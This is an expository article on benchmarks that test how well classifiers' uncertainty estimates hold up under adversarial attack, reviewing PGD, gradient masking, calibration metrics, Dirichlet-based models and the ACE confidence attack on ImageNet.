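# Benchmarks for the Robustness of Uncertainty Estimates under Adversarial Attack

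## Uncertainty estimates, attacks on them, and the parts of a benchmark

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. Most neural-network classifiers also give each prediction an uncertainty estimate, a number that expresses how likely the prediction is to be wrong. People use these estimates to decide when to rely on the classifier. For example, a hospital might accept the diagnoses with low uncertainty and pass the rest to a doctor. An adversarial attack deliberately changes the input, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to cause a wrong prediction, a misleading uncertainty estimate, or both. Benchmarks for the robustness of uncertainty estimates expose a set of models to such attacks and rank the models by how informative their estimates remain.

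The problem is about as old as the standard attacks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attacked a network that read handwritten digits from MNIST, a common test collection. It misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. Adversarial training, which trains the network on altered inputs so that it learns to resist them, reduced the error rate under attack to 17.9 per cent, but the network's confidence still averaged 81.4 per cent on the images it got wrong. Defences have improved a great deal since then, but this gap remains. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared a broad set of current adversarial training methods and found several that raise accuracy under attack but make the uncertainty estimate worse at separating right answers from wrong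 ones.

### From scores to an uncertainty estimate

A network with three classes outputs three scores, which can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Suppose a network gives a photograph the scores 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, their total is 11.11, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts cat. Its confidence, the probability of the predicted class, is 0.67.

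Predictive entropy draws on all the probabilities:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃)

For the cat photograph, the three terms are 0.27, 0.34 and 0.22 (using natural logarithms), so the entropy is 0.83. It would be zero if cat had probability 1, and log 3, about 1.10, if each class had probability one third. Confidence and entropy usually identify the same input as the more uncertain of two, but not always. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 give the same confidence as 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95. Two benchmarks that differ only in whether they use confidence or entropy can therefore rank the same models differently.

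Uncertainty has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a handwritten "5" that could just as well be an "S". Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Someone who knows nothing about fungi cannot tell whether a mushroom is poisonous, but studying fungi reduces the uncertainty. Researchers commonly estimate epistemic uncertainty by collecting several predictions for the same input and measuring how much they disagree. The predictions come either from separately trained networks (an ensemble) or from one network with random units switched off at each pass (dropout).

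Entropy is commonly used to measure aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance between predictions to measure epistemic uncertainty. This convention is loose, because Sournac and colleagues treat entropy as a measure of total uncertainty, and a single set of softmax probabilities is not enough to determine whether high entropy is aleatoric or epistemic.

### How an attacker alters an input

Before measuring robustness, an evaluator has to define a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker lacks them and has to query the network or develop the attack on a substitute network.

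The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, expressed as a radius in a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change to any single value. A budget of 8/255 in this norm lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so a value of 100 may end anywhere between 92 and 108. The ℓ2 norm limits the combined size of all the changes, so a few pixels may change a lot if the others do not change.

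The standard way to find a harmful change within the budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) put it forward as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. PGD works as follows.

1. Choose a random starting point inside the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of an objective with respect to every pixel, which gives the direction in which each pixel would have to move to raise the objective. When the aim is a wrong label, the objective is the classification loss, a number that grows as the probability of the true class shrinks.
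3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step α in that direction.
4. Pull any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

In symbols, xₜ₊₁ = Proj[xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ))]. The method is called "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, is the weak form because it takes a single step of size ε and cannot adjust its direction afterward. Carlini and Wagner (2016) note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the best perturbation.

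Measured accuracy depends on the attack. One adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3 per cent of clean images correctly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. At a budget of 8 levels per colour value, its accuracy was 56.1 per cent under FGSM, 50.0 per cent under seven steps of PGD and 45.8 per cent under twenty. These three accuracies under attack are upper limits on the network's robustness, since a better attack might lower them. Only a certificate, a proof that covers every perturbation within the budget, gives a lower limit.

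### Label attacks and uncertainty attacks

PGD climbs whatever objective the attacker supplies. In a label attack that is the classification loss. In an uncertainty attack the attacker puts the uncertainty estimate itself, for instance the entropy, in its place. An overconfidence attack minimises the estimate, and an underconfidence attack maximises it. Invented scores for the cat photograph show the contrast:

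| Input | Scores (cat, dog, fox) | Probabilities | Prediction | Confidence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | cat | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Label attack | 1.4, 1.6, 0 | 0.41, 0.49, 0.10 | dog | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Overconfidence attack | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 | cat | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Underconfidence attack | 1.4, 1, 0.6 | 0.47, 0.32, 0.21 | cat | 0.47 | 1.05 |

The label attack here also raised the entropy, so a system that rejected every input with entropy above 0.9 would have rejected this one. If larger perturbations were allowed, the attacker could push the dog score far above the others, and the entropy would fall again. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) reports that when an attack targets a wrong class, uncertainty first grows while the prediction flips, then shrinks once the wrong class dominates.

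The same paper sets out a threat model for attacks on uncertainty alone. An uncertainty estimate has no true value to compare it with, so the paper defines a successful attack statistically. Higher uncertainty should go with a higher chance of error, and an attack succeeds if it breaks that association. The attacker does not need to know the true label or change the predicted one. Overconfidence attacks let errors and unfamiliar inputs go unnoticed, while underconfidence attacks send the doctor in the hospital example many cases that needed no second look. In the paper's experiments, attacks aimed only at uncertainty manipulated it more effectively than attacks that also had to cause a misclassification. An evaluator who runs only label attacks can therefore miss weaknesses that an uncertainty attack would find.

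### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

A model may withstand PGD because few harmful perturbations exist, or because its gradients don't guide the attack to the ones that do, which is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Its attacks broke six of those completely and one partially, under the threat model stated in each defence's paper. It also lists warning signs of masking: FGSM beats PGD, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, random search finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, or an attack with no limit on perturbation size still fails on some inputs.

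One of the causes they identified is randomness, which many uncertainty methods use by design. A dropout network switches off different units each time it runs, so a gradient from a single run can point the wrong way. Averaging the gradient over many runs corrects this but multiplies the computation the attack needs.

An adaptive attack goes further by exploiting how a particular defence works. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 detector that applied a threshold to the variance of a dropout network. It caught 96 per cent of adversarial examples, with false alarms on 1 per cent of clean images. Later researchers wrote an attack that changed the label and also pushed the variance past the threshold. It evaded the detector 98 per cent of the time, though it needed notably large perturbations. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues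 (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose creators had already tried adaptive attacks of their own, and concluded that nobody can automate such attacks. This is a problem for benchmarks, which have to run the same attacks on every model to produce comparable scores. Even AutoAttack, a widely used package of label attacks that needs no tuning, is a fixed suite.

### Measuring the quality of an estimate

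One family of measures concerns calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. In the illustration of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 gets 80 of them right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the bins' sizes:

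ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

If 60 predictions have average confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8, and another 40 have confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.65, then ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) points out that a model that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated but useless. With ten equally common classes, its confidence and accuracy are both 0.1, so its ECE is zero. This matters under attack because a model that has lost most of its accuracy can still score well if its confidence drops too. ECE also depends on how the evaluator draws the bins.

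Other measures depend only on how predictions are ordered by uncertainty, that is, on whether wrong predictions have higher uncertainty than right ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance.

AUC-PR is the area under the precision–recall curve. If the task is to find errors, precision is the share of flagged predictions that are errors, and recall is the share of all errors that the system flags. The chance level of AUC-PR equals the share of predictions that are wrong (or correct, if the evaluator treats correct predictions as the class to find). An attack that changes a model's accuracy therefore also changes the chance level, so AUC-PR values measured at different accuracies are not directly comparable.

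Selective classification supplies a third view. The system answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, selective risk is the error rate among those answers, and the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) averages the selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Take five predictions, three right and two wrong, and arrange them from most to least certain:

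| Order, most certain first | AUROC | AUC-PR for errors | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, right, right, wrong, wrong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| right, right, wrong, right, wrong | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| wrong, right, right, right, wrong | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

In the middle row, answering one, two, three, four and five inputs gives selective risks of 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which average 0.20. Accuracy is 60 per cent throughout. In the bottom row, a single error in the most certain position nearly quadruples the AURC of the perfect order. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that this weight on confident errors is excessive and proposes AUGRC instead, which substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of six datasets. One could reply that confident errors are what an attacker wants. A more practical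 problem is that AURC mixes accuracy with ordering, so a model can improve its score by making fewer errors even if its uncertainty estimate gets no better at identifying them. AUROC, by contrast, ignores the number of errors.

Spearman rank correlation measures how closely two rankings of models agree, using ranks in place of scores. When there are no ties, ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. If two rankings of five models start out identical, swapping first with second and fourth with fifth in one of them lowers ρ to 0.8, while swapping only the first and the last lowers it to −0.6. Because a single swap can change ρ this much when there are few models, correlations over a handful of models deserve little weight.

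### The choices that make up a benchmark

The best-known uncertainty benchmarks did not include adversarial attacks. Ovadia and colleagues tested methods on naturally shifted data, using 16 kinds of image corruption, such as blur, at five intensities each, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are of a kind absent from the training data. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues had recommended, is a correction that fits one extra parameter on held-out data. It gave low ECE on ordinary test images but lost much of its advantage as the shift grew. Ensembles performed best under larger shifts. *Uncertainty Baselines* (Nado, Band and colleagues, 2021) later provided a maintained library of 83 baselines from 19 methods on 9 tasks. It also included shifted and OOD data but no attack suite.

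Good results under natural shift carry over poorly to attacks, and Goodfellow and colleagues gave the basic reason. Random noise pushes some pixels in a harmful direction and others in a harmless one, so the effects largely cancel, while an attacker pushes them all in the harmful direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so for a linear score with weights of equal size, this attack moves the score about 55 times (the square root of 3,072) as far as typical random noise of the same size per pixel.

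Nado and colleagues define a benchmark as a choice of base model, training dataset and evaluation metrics. An attacker adds a threat model and an attack suite, and several attacks produce several scores that somebody has to combine. The sections below describe each evaluation by the resulting six choices:

- **Models.** Which architectures and training methods compete, and whether all of them had the same training data and tuning.
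- **Data.** The datasets, and whether they include OOD inputs.
- **Threat model.** The norm, the budget and the attacker's knowledge.
- **Attack suite.** The objectives, the number of steps, and any averaging over random runs. Two suites can share a threat model and still differ in strength, as FGSM and PGD do.
- **Measure.** ECE, AUROC, AUC-PR, AURC or something else, and the uncertainty estimate that goes into it.
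- **Way of combining scores.** Suppose model A has an AURC of 0.02 on clean images and 0.36 under attack, and model B has 0.10 and 0.30. The average puts A first, at 0.19 against 0.20. The worst case puts B first.

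## Dirichlet-based models: an order that reverses as the attack grows

*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) was one of the first large tests of uncertainty estimates under attack. It compared four Dirichlet-based models, which produce an uncertainty estimate in a single pass and so need less computation than ensembles or dropout. On CIFAR-10, the models' ranking on unattacked images reversed completely under attack with a moderate perturbation budget. The final version appeared at ICML in 2021, but the scores quoted here come from the 2020 version.

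### A distribution over probabilities

An ordinary classifier outputs one set of class probabilities, while a Dirichlet-based model outputs a positive number α for each class. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution over all possible sets of class probabilities. Its average gives class k the probability αₖ/α₀, where α₀, called the precision, is the sum of all the α values. The higher the precision, the more tightly the distribution clusters around its average.

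The α values work roughly like counts of evidence. Values of 20, 20 and 20 for cat, dog and fox correspond to plenty of evidence that the three classes are equally likely, while 1, 1 and 1 correspond to almost no evidence at all. Invented values for three photographs show what the extra information adds:

| Photograph | α (cat, dog, fox) | Average probabilities | Predictive entropy | Precision | Differential entropy | Mutual information |
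|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 18, 1, 1 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 | 20 | −4.00 | 0.04 |
| Ambiguous animal | 20, 20, 20 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 60 | −2.93 | 0.02 |
| Unfamiliar object | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 3 | −0.69 | 0.27 |

Predictive entropy does not distinguish the ambiguous animal from the unfamiliar object, but precision, differential entropy and mutual information do. Differential entropy measures how spread out the Dirichlet distribution is, and it can be negative. Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the sets of probabilities drawn from the distribution, which leaves the epistemic part. The ambiguous animal is the most certain case according to precision and mutual information, but the clear cat is the most certain according to differential entropy.

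### Four ways to train the same output

Training a network only on familiar images does not ensure that it outputs low α values on unfamiliar ones. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021), a survey of this family, notes that well-behaved estimates are hard to obtain and lists three remedies: OOD examples during training, distillation from other networks, and density estimation. Three of the four models in the study use one remedy each, and the fourth, EvNet, uses none.

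PriorNet needs a set of OOD images for training. Its loss trains it to output a Dirichlet distribution with a high α for the correct class when the image is familiar, and a flat one with every α equal to 1 when the image is OOD. For CIFAR-10, Kopetzki and colleagues took the OOD images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes. The other three models were trained without these images, so the comparison with PriorNet was not on equal data.

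PostNet compresses each input to a short code, six numbers long in this study, and estimates how densely the training examples of each class lie around that code. The α value of a class grows with this density, so an input far from all training data should get a low α for every class. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, designed the model to work without OOD examples. All three also took part in the comparison, so it was not an independent test of PostNet, although PostNet did not perform especially well.

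To build DDNet, the evaluator trains an ensemble of five ordinary networks, then a sixth network whose Dirichlet distribution makes the five networks' predictions as probable as possible. The distribution has to spread out where the five disagree. EvNet is the simplest of the four models. It minimises the expected squared error between the true label (1 for the correct class, 0 for the rest) and class probabilities drawn from its Dirichlet distribution.

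### The set-up

The study used two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and two tabular ones. Segment has 18 attributes for each of 2,310 image regions, and Sensorless Drive has 49 for each of 58,509 measurements of motor currents. On each dataset, the four models used similar base networks, and the study tuned each model's training settings separately. Every score is an average over five training runs.

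The study used FGSM and PGD attacks at radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, aimed at either the label or the uncertainty estimate. It lists both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, but the scores discussed here fit only ℓ2. Inputs run from 0 to 1, so an ℓ∞ radius of 1 would let the attacker replace the whole image, yet the models still classified about nine in ten MNIST digits correctly at that radius.

When an attacker spreads a fixed ℓ2 radius evenly over an input, each value changes more if the input has fewer values. A radius of 0.5 spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by 0.009, or about 2 levels out of 255. Spread over the 49 attributes of Sensorless Drive, the same radius moves each by 0.071, about eight times as much. The models fail at much smaller radii on the tabular data, as this difference would suggest.

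The study used this set-up to test whether certainty still indicates a correct prediction, whether uncertainty reveals that an input was attacked, and whether the model can still separate familiar from unfamiliar data.

### Certainty as a sign of correctness

For the first question, Kopetzki and colleagues attacked the label and measured how well the models' certainty separated right predictions from wrong ones. The table gives the AUC-PR on CIFAR-10 under PGD, on a scale from 0 to 100, with accuracy in brackets:

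| Model | Unattacked | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 98.7 (89.5) | 88.6 (73.5) | 56.2 (51.7) | 7.8 (13.2) | 1.2 (2.2) |
| EvNet | 97.9 (89.8) | 85.9 (71.7) | 57.2 (48.8) | 10.2 (11.5) | 4.0 (2.7) |
| DDNet | 97.6 (86.1) | 91.8 (73.9) | 78.3 (59.1) | 18.1 (20.5) | 0.8 (1.5) |
| PriorNet | 92.9 (88.2) | 77.7 (77.8) | 60.5 (68.4) | 37.6 (54.0) | 24.9 (37.9) |

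PostNet leads on unattacked images and DDNet leads at radius 0.1, with PriorNet last in both cases. At radius 0.5, PriorNet leads by a wide margin, and the order is the exact reverse of the unattacked one (Spearman correlation −1). The table compares only four models, but the gaps at radius 0.5 are large. An evaluator who published only one column could have recommended any of three models, depending on the column.

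Much of this reversal comes from the metric, AUC-PR. The study's scores make sense only if correct predictions are the positive class, because the AUC-PR falls to zero when a model gets nothing right. The chance level therefore equals the model's accuracy. PostNet's accuracy fell from 89.5% on unattacked images to 13.2% at radius 0.5, so part of the fall in its score reflects the extra errors rather than worse uncertainty estimates.

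There is also a floor. If a share a of the predictions is correct, the worst possible order puts every error ahead of every correct prediction. By the time the evaluator has found a fraction r of the correct ones, precision is ar/(1 − a + ar), and averaging this over all r from 0 to 1 gives

lowest AUC-PR = 1 + (1 − a) · ln(1 − a) / a

At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, this puts the four models in a different light:

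| Model | Reported AUC-PR | Random order | Worst possible order |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriorNet | 37.6 | 54.0 | 33.9 |
| DDNet | 18.1 | 20.5 | 11.0 |
| EvNet | 10.2 | 11.5 | 6.0 |
| PostNet | 7.8 | 13.2 | 6.9 |

All four models score below chance. PriorNet ranks first because it still classifies 54 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 20.5 per cent for DDNet, the next most accurate, but it orders its predictions almost as badly as its accuracy allows. Relative to chance, PriorNet is the weakest of the four on unattacked images and at radii 0.1 and 0.2 as well, and at 0.1 its certainty already carries no information about correctness. PostNet's certainty also loses information under attack, as its score drops from far above chance on unattacked images to near the lowest possible score at 0.5.

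Scores may fall below chance because uncertainty shrinks again once a wrong class dominates, as in the experiments of Ledda, Angioni and colleagues. Many errors would then have high certainty, while the remaining correct predictions would often be ones the attack nearly changed, close to a boundary between classes, where certainty is low. An operator who accepted only the most certain predictions would keep mostly errors.

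The choice of uncertainty measure matters less here. The 2020 version reports the same CIFAR-10 scores twice, once under differential entropy and once under precision. The scores in the first table probably belong to precision, because the paper's FGSM results give slightly different unattacked scores for differential entropy, such as 90.1 for PriorNet. With mutual information, PriorNet again moves from last place to first, although EvNet is last at radius 0.5.

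The other datasets don't show quite the same reversal. On MNIST, all four models still score above 96 at radius 0.5, and PriorNet does not rank first until radius 2. On Segment, PostNet moves in the opposite direction, from last at radius 0.1 (77.6, against 95.9 or more for the others) to first at 0.5 (11.1). It also has the highest accuracy at 0.5, so AUC-PR again follows accuracy.

### How far to trust the attacks

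PriorNet's accuracy at radius 0.5 is suspicious because none of these models had been trained to resist attacks. Training on OOD images may have made PriorNet more robust, or gradient masking may have weakened PGD. Two fixed gradient attacks can't distinguish between these explanations, so it is unclear whether PriorNet's lead at this radius reflects real robustness.

The study's scores suggest that PGD was not always a strong attack. At radius 0.1 on CIFAR-10, FGSM reduced the accuracy of all four models slightly more than PGD did. On Segment at radius 0.2, the gap was large, with DDNet at 36.2 per cent accuracy under FGSM and 45.7 per cent under PGD. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern among the warning signs of masking, though badly chosen step sizes could also cause it.

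PostNet on Sensorless Drive gives clearer evidence. Its accuracy under PGD falls to 4.0 per cent at radius 0.5, then rises to 11.3 per cent at radius 4. An attacker allowed radius 4 could reuse the perturbations found at radius 0.5, so the model's true accuracy under attack at radius 4 cannot exceed 4.0 per cent. The rise means that PGD became less effective as the radius grew.

### Uncertainty as an alarm for attacks

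Malinin and Gales (2018) proposed Prior Networks as detectors of adversarial attacks, but warned that attackers can design inputs to evade a detector. Kopetzki and colleagues tested the idea on all four models by mixing attacked inputs with clean ones and checking whether the attacked ones had higher uncertainty. The lowest AUC-PR scores are about 30.7, the minimum possible when half the inputs are attacked, which implies an equal mix and a chance score of 50.

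How well PostNet detects attacks depends heavily on which attack is used. Under FGSM, it looks nearly perfect on Sensorless Drive, scoring 98.4 at radius 0.1 and 99.9 at 0.5. Under PGD, it scores 47.7 and 36.9, which is worse than guessing. On Segment at radius 0.5, it scores 99.5 under FGSM and 47.0 under PGD. This is probably because FGSM's single long step often lands far from any training data, where a density-based model should give high uncertainty, while PGD tends to end among examples of another class. Someone who tested PostNet with FGSM alone would have judged it a good detector, but an attacker would have evaded it by taking several smaller steps instead of one.

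Some models detect PGD label attacks well above chance in some settings, although the study concludes that none can, whichever uncertainty measure is used. On MNIST, PriorNet detects PGD attacks of radius 0.5 with an AUC-PR of 97.1. However, it still classifies 97.4 per cent of the attacked digits correctly, so rejecting them all would mostly discard correct answers. On CIFAR-10 at radius 4, PostNet scores 31.2, close to the lowest possible score, with precision as the uncertainty measure, and 80.7, well above chance, with mutual information. These results do not show that detection would work against an adaptive attack, because the attacks were designed only to change the label, not to keep uncertainty low.

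### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate

For the third question the attacker used PGD on the differential entropy itself, with underconfidence attacks on familiar inputs and overconfidence attacks on unfamiliar ones. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar ones from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. AUROC suits this comparison better than AUC-PR because its chance level is always 50 on the study's scale:

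| Model | Unattacked | Underconfidence, 0.2 | Underconfidence, 0.5 | Overconfidence, 0.2 | Overconfidence, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 87.0 | 56.3 | 30.2 | 54.3 | 33.5 |
| PriorNet | 62.4 | 35.9 | 13.8 | 35.6 | 14.8 |
| DDNet | 87.0 | 63.6 | 29.3 | 66.1 | 26.2 |
| EvNet | 88.0 | 51.7 | 24.6 | 60.7 | 47.9 |

At radius 0.5, every model scores below chance against both underconfidence and overconfidence attacks. PriorNet, which performs best under label attacks at this radius, is last in every column. DDNet performs best at radius 0.2, but at 0.5 PostNet is best against underconfidence attacks and EvNet is best against overconfidence attacks. A benchmark that attacked in only one direction would not show this difference.

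PriorNet is also the weakest model on unattacked images, even though it was the only one trained on OOD data. It had learned to mark CIFAR-100 images as unfamiliar, which evidently helped little with house numbers. On MNIST, where the OOD images were clothes in training and Japanese characters in testing, it scored 99.8 without an attack and 97.1 under an underconfidence attack of radius 1. On Segment, PriorNet scored 17.1 without an attack and DDNet scored 4.1. Both models were usually more certain about regions of sky, which were absent from their training data, than about the classes they were trained on.

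The models' ranking also depends on the uncertainty measure. When precision replaced differential entropy, EvNet's unattacked score on CIFAR-10 and SVHN dropped from 88.0 to 61.2, and it fell from first place to third.

On Sensorless Drive, PostNet again appears to recover at large radii, with its AUROC under overconfidence attacks rising from 27.3 at radius 0.5 to 99.5 at radius 4. The higher score is not evidence of robustness, because an attacker allowed a radius of 4 can also use the smaller perturbations that succeed at 0.5. Kopetzki and colleagues suggest that PostNet's density-based design explains its better scores under large perturbations. The design may well explain why the attack fails there, since a density that is nearly zero far from the data leaves little gradient to follow.

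### Attempts at robust training

Kopetzki and colleagues then trained the models on attacked inputs, using PGD against either the label or the differential entropy. Training on label attacks changed accuracy on CIFAR-10 very little. At radius 0.5, accuracy rose from 54.0 to 55.8 per cent for PriorNet, from 20.5 to 23.6 for DDNet and from 11.5 to 14.6 for EvNet, but fell from 13.2 to 12.8 for PostNet. Training on uncertainty attacks gave similar accuracies.

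Robust training had a mixed effect on the uncertainty estimates. At radius 0.5, DDNet's AUC-PR for correct predictions improved from 18.1 to 24.8, slightly above its new accuracy, which is the chance level. At radius 0.1, PriorNet's AUC-PR fell from 77.7 to 54.0 and EvNet's from 85.9 to 62.9. EvNet's accuracy at that radius rose from 71.7 to 78.3 per cent, but its AUC-PR went from above chance to below it, so its certainty became misleading. Robust training also did not restore the models' ability to separate familiar from unfamiliar images.

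These accuracy gains are small compared with those of Mądry and colleagues, whose adversarially trained network kept almost half its CIFAR-10 accuracy under a much larger attack. The obstacle may therefore have been the training procedure rather than the Dirichlet output. The 2020 version also computed certificates by adding random noise to the inputs, and found models that were provably stable on familiar or on unfamiliar data, but hardly ever on both.

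The final version, by Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), still answers no to all three questions and calls the effect of adversarial training minor. It adds a better defence, median smoothing, which it reports increases robustness significantly. The basic idea is to evaluate a model on many noisy copies of an input and take the median of the outputs. A few extreme values barely move a median, so an attacker has to shift the output for about half of the noisy copies. Median smoothing needs many passes per input, so it loses some of the speed that made Dirichlet-based models attractive.

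Later work on this family shows how much such comparisons depend on training choices, even without an attacker. Charpentier (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Independent and Non-Independent Data*, tested NatPN, a successor to PostNet, on CIFAR-100. Across training schemes, its accuracy ranged only from 71.1 to 72.0 per cent, but its score for recognising unfamiliar images with the epistemic estimate ranged from 52.3 to 69.0. Across four network architectures, the same score ranged from 81.8 to 90.2. In the 2020 comparison, PostNet, DDNet and EvNet were within one point of each other on unattacked CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, so a different training scheme could easily change their order.

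## Attacks that change confidence and leave the predicted label alone

The label attacks of Kopetzki and colleagues lowered accuracy and distorted the uncertainty estimates at the same time. An attacker can also distort the estimates alone, by altering each input without changing its predicted label. A benchmark that reports only accuracy under attack gives a model the same score before and after such an attack, however misleading its confidence has become. Most certificates have the same gap. *CalCErt* (2026) points out that they guarantee that the predicted class stays the same within the budget, but that a model can remain correct while its confidence becomes arbitrarily high or low.

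### Reversing the order of right and wrong predictions

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack called ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation). It lowers the confidence of correct predictions and raises the confidence of wrong ones without changing the predicted label.

1. Query the target model for its predicted class and compare this with the true class.
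2. Compute the gradient of the confidence in the predicted class with respect to every pixel, and keep only the signs.
3. If the prediction is correct, move every pixel by ε against the gradient, which lowers the confidence. If it is wrong, move every pixel by ε along the gradient, which raises the confidence.
4. Query the model again. If the predicted class has not changed, use the altered input.
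5. If it has changed, halve ε and go back to step 3. After 15 failed attempts, use the original input.

Four invented predictions show the effect:

| | Correct predictions | Wrong prediction | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.6 | 75% | 1 | 0.06 |
| After the attack | 0.62, 0.61, 0.60 | 0.75 | 75% | 0 | 0.52 |

The attack lowers AUROC from 1 to 0, because all three correct predictions have higher confidence than the wrong one before the attack and none does afterward. A user who accepts only predictions with confidence above 0.65 accepts the three correct predictions before the attack and only the wrong one afterward.

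The attacker needs the true label to know whether to raise or lower the model's confidence, which Galil and El-Yaniv call a weakness of ACE for large-scale attacks. They suggest that another accurate model could supply the labels. Some attackers would not need them. For example, someone trying to bankrupt a lender could raise the confidence of every decision to grant a loan and lower the confidence of every refusal.

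The white-box version of ACE takes the gradient from the target model. The black-box version takes it from a substitute, in this case ten ResNet50 networks, and queries the target only for its predicted labels.

### Results on ImageNet

The main tests used five networks and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The black-box budgets were 0.0005, 0.005 and 0.05 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, and the white-box budgets were ten times smaller. A budget of 0.005 is about 1.3 levels out of 255. At 0.0005 or less, rounding to whole levels would erase the perturbation, so an attacker would have to feed the values straight into the network instead of using an ordinary image file.

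The table gives the AURC, multiplied by 1,000, with softmax confidence as the estimate. The last two columns follow from the accuracy. If a share w of the predictions is wrong, a random order gives an AURC of w. The worst order puts every error first, so the selective risk is 1 up to coverage w and then equals w divided by the coverage. Averaging this risk over all coverages gives an AURC of w(1 − ln w).

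| Model | Accuracy | Unattacked | Black-box, 0.005 | White-box, 0.005 | Random order | Worst order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 77.2% | 66.8 | 209.8 | 521.6 | 229 | 566 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.7% | 69.1 | 185.1 | 553.3 | 223 | 558 |
| ResNet50 | 76.0% | 69.9 | 436.9 | 555.4 | 240 | 582 |
| VGG16 | 73.5% | 80.5 | 207.8 | 572.3 | 265 | 617 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9% | 89.7 | 236.9 | 624.8 | 282 | 638 |

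The white-box attack brings every network close to the worst possible ranking by confidence, in which all errors rank above all correct predictions. On EfficientNetB0, a user who accepted only the most confident 20 per cent of predictions would get almost nothing but errors. The five networks are in the same order as without an attack, but this is weak evidence about their robustness. All of them score close to the worst possible value, which depends only on accuracy.

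In the black-box column, ResNet50 drops from third place to last, and it is the only network whose order is worse than random. This is probably because the substitute also consists of ResNet50 networks, so its gradients fit this target best. Galil and El-Yaniv's tests on ensembles support this explanation, since a substitute with the target's architecture did more damage than one with other architectures. If the substitute had been built from VGG16 networks, VGG16 might well have ranked last.

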